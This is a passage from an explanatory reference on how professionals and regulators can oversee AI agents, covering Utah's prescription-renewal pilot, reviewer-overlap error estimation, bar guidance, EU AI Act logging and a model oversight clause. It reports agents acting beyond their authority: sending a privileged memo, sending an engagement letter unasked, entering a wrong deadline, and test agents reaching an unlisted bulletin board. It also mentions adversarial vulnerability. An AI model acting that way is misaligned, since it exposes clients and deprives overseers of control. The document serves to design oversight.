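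In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). For the next phase, Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a check of every case. The first term ran to October 2026, and the state said it would have to decide whether to continue. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more health pilots that month, and that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

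### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A firm can also have two people check the same work separately to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer therefore seems to catch about half of the errors. If her 15 are half of the total, there are about 30 errors. Together the reviewers found 25, which leaves about five that neither noticed.

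The general formula for estimating the total number of errors is (errors the first reviewer found × errors the second reviewer found) ÷ errors both found. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers works only if one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Usually it raises that chance, because some errors are more obvious than others. Suppose a document has 20 obvious errors, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones, each with a 5% chance. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, and about 16 of those will be the same. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 25 errors, but there are 60. The overlap is misleadingly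 large because both reviewers found mostly the obvious errors.

Two copies of one AI model are likely to have this problem, and so are two doctors who can both see the AI's recommendation. Reviewers with different specialities can cause the opposite mistake. A lawyer who checks the citations and an accountant who checks the damages may find almost none of the same errors, and the formula would then give a total that is far too high.

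Utah could use this method for Nolla Health's prescriptions if the two doctors each record their objections before seeing the other's. The method would not work on Doctronic's published figures, because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned.

### Errors outside the list

All of these calculations start from a list, such as the discarded documents, the negative slides or the calls in a log. They cannot account for items missing from that list, so auditors test separately whether it is complete.

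In the lawsuit, recall was about 90%, counting only the relevant documents that the company collected. Its managers might also have sent 2,000 relevant text messages about the dispute on phones that nobody collected. The review would then have found 8,000 of 10,900 relevant items, or 73%, but the estimate from the sample of discards would still be 90%. A laboratory has a similar limit, because a doctor taking a smear can miss the abnormal part of the cervix, and rescreening every slide would not find cells that were never on one.

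In Utah, Doctronic's monthly sample comes from "all processed renewals". If the system cannot match a patient to the photograph of a pill bottle, it shows a message that it cannot help, with an email address for technical support. Depending on what the company counts as processed, someone who gives up at that point and runs out of medicine may never be eligible for the sample. The state could find such cases by sampling from everyone who started a request.

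An ordinary sample also contains few deliberate attacks. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside test of Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use, although the office thinks the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users. Hundreds of renewals for honest patients would be poor evidence of how the system responds when someone tries to trick it.

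For the lawyer, the list is the action log. If the log omitted the email with the privileged memo, she would not find that email even if she read every call in the log.

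## How the rules could change for agents

In the constructed case, the surest way to prevent the misdirected email would have been to require the lawyer's approval before the agent could send any email. Bar associations have begun to write guidance on agents. Most of it similarly restricts what an agent may do alone, but rarely identifies which of the agent's output surfaces a lawyer must examine.

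### What bar associations tell lawyers about agents

The State Bar of California added a section on agents to its practical guidance in 2026. Internet for Lawyers, a legal education company, dates the update to May. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them on its own. They also must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. They must limit which firm systems an agent can reach, because a badly configured agent could carry one client's information into another client's matter.

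The rule on sending information clearly covers the email with the privileged memo, but no specific rule covers the wrong deadline in the firm's own calendar. Lawyers are responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and a calendar entry might be an output. But the guidance also refers to systems that generate "outputs, recommendations, or actions", which suggests that an action is not an output. The general principle that more autonomy calls for more oversight is sensible, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether to open the calendar.

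The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, gives the example of an agent on a law firm's website with the goal of engaging a new client. The agent might create one sub-agent to collect the person's details, another to draft an engagement letter and another to update the firm's client records. It might send the letter without telling the lawyer if doing so serves the goal. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the firm could acquire a client it never meant to accept.

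The opinion describes lawyer approval of an agent's autonomous actions as "prudent", which is weaker than California's prohibitions. But it does say that the software should automatically notify a responsible lawyer of each conversation, and that the lawyer or trained staff should review it promptly. This review would catch the engagement letter after it had gone out, but perhaps soon enough to correct the misunderstanding. The opinion also tells lawyers to look beyond the vendor, because its product may pass confidential information to other companies whose software it uses.

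NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a commentary on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, notes that Oregon treats the lawyer as supervising the company that provides the agent, rather than supervising the agent as an assistant. Supervising a company mostly involves checking its contracts, security and reputation. Those checks are worthwhile, but they don't show what the agent told a particular person, so Oregon's separate advice to review conversations matters more than the legal classification.

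Alabama comes closest to a duty to examine records. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client, enters the filing deadline and updates the case management system. It says that before using such an agent, lawyers should set up a documented human checkpoint that the agent must pass before taking any action, define in writing what it may do alone, and ask the vendor about audit trails. Once the agent is in use, they should regularly audit its activity logs for errors and unauthorised actions.

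This is good advice, though it leaves open how often to audit, how much of the log to read and how to tell whether the log is complete. The everyday checklist at the end of the document omits the audit. It covers whether the lawyer has reviewed all AI-generated content and saw messages to clients before they went out, but has no item for logs, calendars or changed files. The guidance also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents by Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman. One would require an agent to disclose every source it relied on, but none would require it to list everything it did.

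The New York State Bar Association's October guidelines cover agents separately in Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". It is the last of the guidelines on supervision, while the guideline on verifying AI-assisted work comes under diligence. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, a vendor's blog post, explains that the guidelines do not amend the state's conduct rules.

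Florida may be next. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion that would bar agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. It also gives an example of how far a simple task can spread. An agent told to manage a lawyer's calendar might read her emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and propose agendas, each of which has its own risks. Lawyers would also have to tell clients when an AI program is writing to or recording them. A committee is due to vote on the opinion in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

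Lawyers in different states could therefore face different expectations for the same product. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national framework within the ABA's model rules, according to Law360. A common rule would also help vendors, who could build one set of approvals and logs for all their legal customers.

### Logging and human oversight in the EU

A lawyer can't audit an AI system's log if the vendor didn't build the system to keep one. The EU's AI Act addresses this by placing duties on the makers of AI systems as well as on the organisations that use them.

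In the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to record events automatically throughout its life. The instructions must explain how users can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

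These duties would give professionals much of the evidence they currently have to negotiate for. But Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It does not require an inventory of everything the system left behind, or a comparison with records that someone else holds. The power to reverse an output works better for a credit score than for an email, and the six-month minimum is short for professional records.

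The duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, which include the articles on logging and oversight. The starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for high-risk AI embedded in products is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

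Much professional work will remain outside these duties even then. Annex III includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, and systems that triage emergency patients. It does not list a private lawyer's drafting agent, an auditor's contract tool or an engineer's design assistant. Medical software can qualify as high-risk because it is part of a regulated device, but a scribe that only writes notes may not. The agent in the constructed case would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so the lawyer's protection would still depend on her profession's rules and her contract with the vendor.

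### Seven options and one brief

Regulators who want to go further have at least seven options. The constructed case allows a rough comparison of them. As before, the lawyer spends 40 minutes checking the brief and two minutes on each tool call she examines. Checking each of the other eight lasting effects now takes her three minutes instead of two, because she has to open attachments and look up the rule on deadlines.

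| Requirement | Minutes | Email with privileged memo | Wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the deliverable only | 40 | Missed | Missed |
| Check every step | 468 | Could find it, after sending | Could find it |
| Approve external or irreversible acts in advance | 52 | Could stop it | Missed |
| List permitted surfaces, match them with an independent log and examine each effect | 64 | Could find it, after sending | Could find it |
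| Check a random 20 calls | 80 | 9% chance, after sending | 9% chance |
| Qualify the tool or rely on an outside report | 40, plus time to assess the evidence | Missed | Missed |
| Make the vendor liable | 40 | Missed | Missed |

The times are invented, and "could" assumes that she notices what is in front of her. The 52 minutes include twelve for approving the three emails and the query to an outside service. In the fourth option, software does the matching and she examines the results.

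Checking only the deliverable finds neither error, but it takes little work and everybody understands it. It is also the right rule for some agents. If a firm lets an agent write to only one folder and blocks its outside connections, there is little to check besides the document. A rule could therefore let firms check only the deliverable if they restrict the agent's permissions in this way. That would be especially useful to a small practice, which can switch off a connection more easily than it can hire somebody to monitor it.

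Checking every step takes more time than the agent saved. The best argument for it is that it could reveal things the other options would miss, such as an adverse case the agent found but left out of the brief. A lawyer might reasonably do it in a matter where one omitted case could decide the outcome. A general rule requiring it would probably lead to dishonest certificates, since few people would read 214 entries attentively for every motion.

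### Approval before the agent acts

Of the seven options, only approval in advance can prevent the disclosure. But people may approve requests out of habit. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

The lawyer is better placed than the testers in some ways, because she would receive four requests rather than fifty or more and would know the client and the memo. The request could show the attachment's contents instead of its file name, and software could block any document that the firm has marked as privileged. Nobody seems to have tested whether lawyers would refuse the right emails under these conditions, so a regulator should be cautious about relying on approval alone.

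Published proposals already use this idea. The legal software company Filevine, in the National Law Review, recommends a "release click", which would give a lawyer the chance to stop an agent's email before it goes to a client, an opponent or a court. Filevine also sorts tasks by colour. Agents may work alone on green tasks, such as document organisation and basic scheduling. A lawyer verifies yellow tasks, such as research memos, and agents may not do red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations, on their own. But a firm could easily classify a calendar entry as basic scheduling, and an agent could then enter a wrong deadline without a lawyer checking it.

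Tasks that look administrative can have serious legal effects, so a firm should classify tasks by the harm they could do. A rule on irreversible acts could cover deadlines by requiring approval of any entry that other people will rely on without checking, but this would increase the number of approval requests.

### Lists, logs and who else may read them

The rules could require the firm, before the agent begins, to list every system where the agent may send, change or save anything. This would give the lawyer a place to start checking. Afterwards, software would compare those systems' records with the agent's log, and the lawyer would examine each lasting effect. She could find both errors in 64 minutes, which would leave 396 of the 460 minutes the agent saved her, but she would find the email too late.

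A list should also cover what an agent can read. Advice for companies' legal departments in the National Law Review recommends regular audits of system activity, including what internal data an AI system can access on its own. In the constructed case, such an audit might have revealed that an agent writing scheduling emails could open the folder of privileged memos.

Such logs carry risks for lawyers. The Alabama State Bar warns that prompts, drafts and interaction logs may be discoverable, meaning the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand them. This could happen if a party's use of AI is in dispute, or if the logs are on a system whose contents the firm has to preserve for a case. A complete log would also put confidential information from many matters in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

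The comparison doesn't require a second copy of everything. For an email, the log could hold the message's identifier, the time, the recipients and a digital fingerprint of the attachment, while the text stays in the mail system. The firm would still have to preserve relevant logs once it expects a lawsuit, and the log alone could reveal whom it was writing to. But it would have far less to disclose or lose than if it stored full transcripts. Filevine instead advises lawyers to save the reasoning log of high-stakes tasks in the client's permanent file. That log may help explain a decision later, but it is an unreliable record of what an agent did and may contain confidential speculation about the client's weaknesses.

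The objection about cost is harder to answer for small practices. Alabama applies the same duties to sole practitioners as to large firms, while recognising that their resources and risks differ. It also recommends that a second lawyer or senior paralegal review AI-assisted briefs, which a lawyer who works alone can't arrange without paying somebody. A list of surfaces could be less of a burden if vendors supplied it. A lawyer with five connected services could check a one-page list in a few minutes, but she could not reasonably build the software that compares the list with the log.

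Sampling suits large organisations better than small ones. The lawyer's twenty calls would probably miss both errors even with a stated error limit, but a firm could test that limit over many cases. A sole practitioner whose agent leaves 40 lasting effects a month would have to check every one for seven and a half months to collect the 300 error-free items that a 1% limit requires, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then. Small practices could pool their results through a vendor or professional body, although differences in their settings would make the pooled figure less reliable.

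### Evidence and liability from vendors

Tool qualification or an outside assurance report could spare each firm from testing the same product. For an assurance report, an independent accountant examines a vendor's controls and gives an opinion that customers can use. Auditors already rely on such reports when a client outsources its payroll. For an AI agent, the accountant could check whether the log includes the actions of sub-agents, whether the agent can delete entries, and how long the vendor keeps them.

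This is also the best answer to vendor secrecy. A company may refuse to show thousands of law firms how its logging works but be willing to show one accountant who has a duty of confidentiality. However, the report covers only the vendor's part of the system. These reports usually state which controls customers must run themselves, and limiting an agent's access to privileged files would probably be among them. The lawyer could therefore have a report that found no problems and still have sent the memo. A report can also go out of date whenever the vendor changes the product.

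Making vendors liable gives them a reason to fix faults that no customer can see. Oregon's warning about software behind the vendor's own product strengthens the case, because a small firm can't realistically inspect a supplier's supplier. The best objection is that vendors don't choose how customers use an agent. If the vendor had to pay for every disclosure, it might raise its prices or refuse to serve lawyers. Dividing liability according to what each party controls would be fairer. In the constructed case, the vendor would be liable for a log that omitted the email, and the firm would be liable for giving the agent access to the privileged folder without an approval step. Even full compensation would not restore the memo's confidentiality.

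The options work better together, and combining them may take little extra time. The lawyer could examine the three emails and the query before the agent sends them, and the two file edits, the calendar entry and the memory note afterwards. That is still eight effects at three minutes each, so the total remains 64 minutes. She would have a chance to stop the email and could correct the deadline before it passed. But the agent would have to wait for her, and if she is in court all day, that delay may matter more than twelve minutes of her time.

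Even this combination would need a separate test for omissions, such as the judge's special rules that the agent never looked up.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this reference, not a regulator's proposal. It combines approval before an agent acts, an inventory afterward, and the auditor's test for missing material.

A professional who uses an AI agent must ensure that a competent person does the following:

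1. Before the agent starts, list every system in which it may send, change or save anything, and block its access to others as far as practicable.
2. Approve each act that would send information outside the organisation, or that nobody could fully reverse, after seeing its full content. Standing approval is enough for a narrow class of acts if software enforces the limits.
3. Before relying on the work, match the records of the listed systems with a log that the agent cannot alter, and examine each lasting effect. For effects unlikely to cause serious harm, a sample is enough if it is large enough to test an error limit fixed in advance.
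4. Test whether anything the task required is missing, starting from a source that the agent did not prepare.
5. Keep the list, the approvals and the results for as long as the rest of the file.

An organisation that controls the agent's permissions or records is responsible for the duties that depend on them.

Standing approval is necessary because an agent doing legal research may send sixty queries to a database, and a lawyer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. It is also the easiest part to misuse. If the firm gave standing approval for "scheduling emails", the privileged memo would still go out. Approval for "scheduling emails without attachments" would stop it, provided the software, not the agent, checked for attachments.

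The list will sometimes be wrong, because an agent with a web browser may reach places that nobody listed, like the bulletin board that OpenAI's test agents used. The records should therefore include the firm's network log where there is one, and any unlisted destination should count as a problem to investigate. A sole practitioner may have no network log, so what the clause required of her would depend heavily on the words "as far as practicable". A disciplinary board could reasonably ask whether she chose a product that offered the necessary controls.

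The clause removes the incentive to leave a log unopened, because failing to look at it would be a breach even if no harm followed. An inspector could ask to see the results, but could not tell from a completed record whether somebody had looked carefully.

### Adapting it to each profession

For lawyers, the second duty would cover filings, messages to opponents and engagement letters like the one in Oregon's example. Approving a document would not replace the duty to verify its citations. The rules should expressly mention court deadlines and call for a person or a conventional calendar program to calculate them a second time, because matching the records will not expose a wrong date. The fourth duty would require lawyers at least to search for adverse authority and check the judge's own rules. Lawyers would also need to keep the log separate from material they routinely disclose, and to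 set a retention period before any dispute makes deleting the log improper.

In medicine, the last sentence of the clause matters most, since the hospital usually chooses an agent's permissions and keeps its logs. The hospital would supply the list and do the matching, while the doctor would approve orders and messages to patients. The clause would also need a duty to follow up corrections. When a doctor corrects a note, the software should list every order and message based on the old version. The test for omissions should happen before the hospital deletes the recording. Emergencies need an exception, because waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting. A hospital could approve a narrow emergency protocol in advance and review each use afterwards.

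Accountants could adopt the third and fourth duties almost unchanged, since they already test records in both directions. A change to a supplier's bank details would need approval from a second person, however small the next payment. Auditors would need a stricter first duty. An audit firm's agent should not be able to correct any entry in the client's ledger, because the firm would then be auditing its own work. American auditors generally have to keep their working papers for seven years, but an AI vendor may delete its logs after 30 days, so the firm would have to export any logs it needs during the audit.

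For engineers, the first duty would cover assumptions as well as systems. Before an agent designs a retaining wall, the engineer in responsible charge would decide which groundwater level it may use, which files it may change and which decisions it must refer back. A conventional checking program could examine many of the lasting effects, including changes to the scripts that test the design. The second duty would cover every answer to a contractor and every approval of a substitution, and the engineer would see the revised connection and its load calculation beside each request. Showing only the drawing would not be enough, because the Hyatt's engineers saw the changed drawing and approved it.
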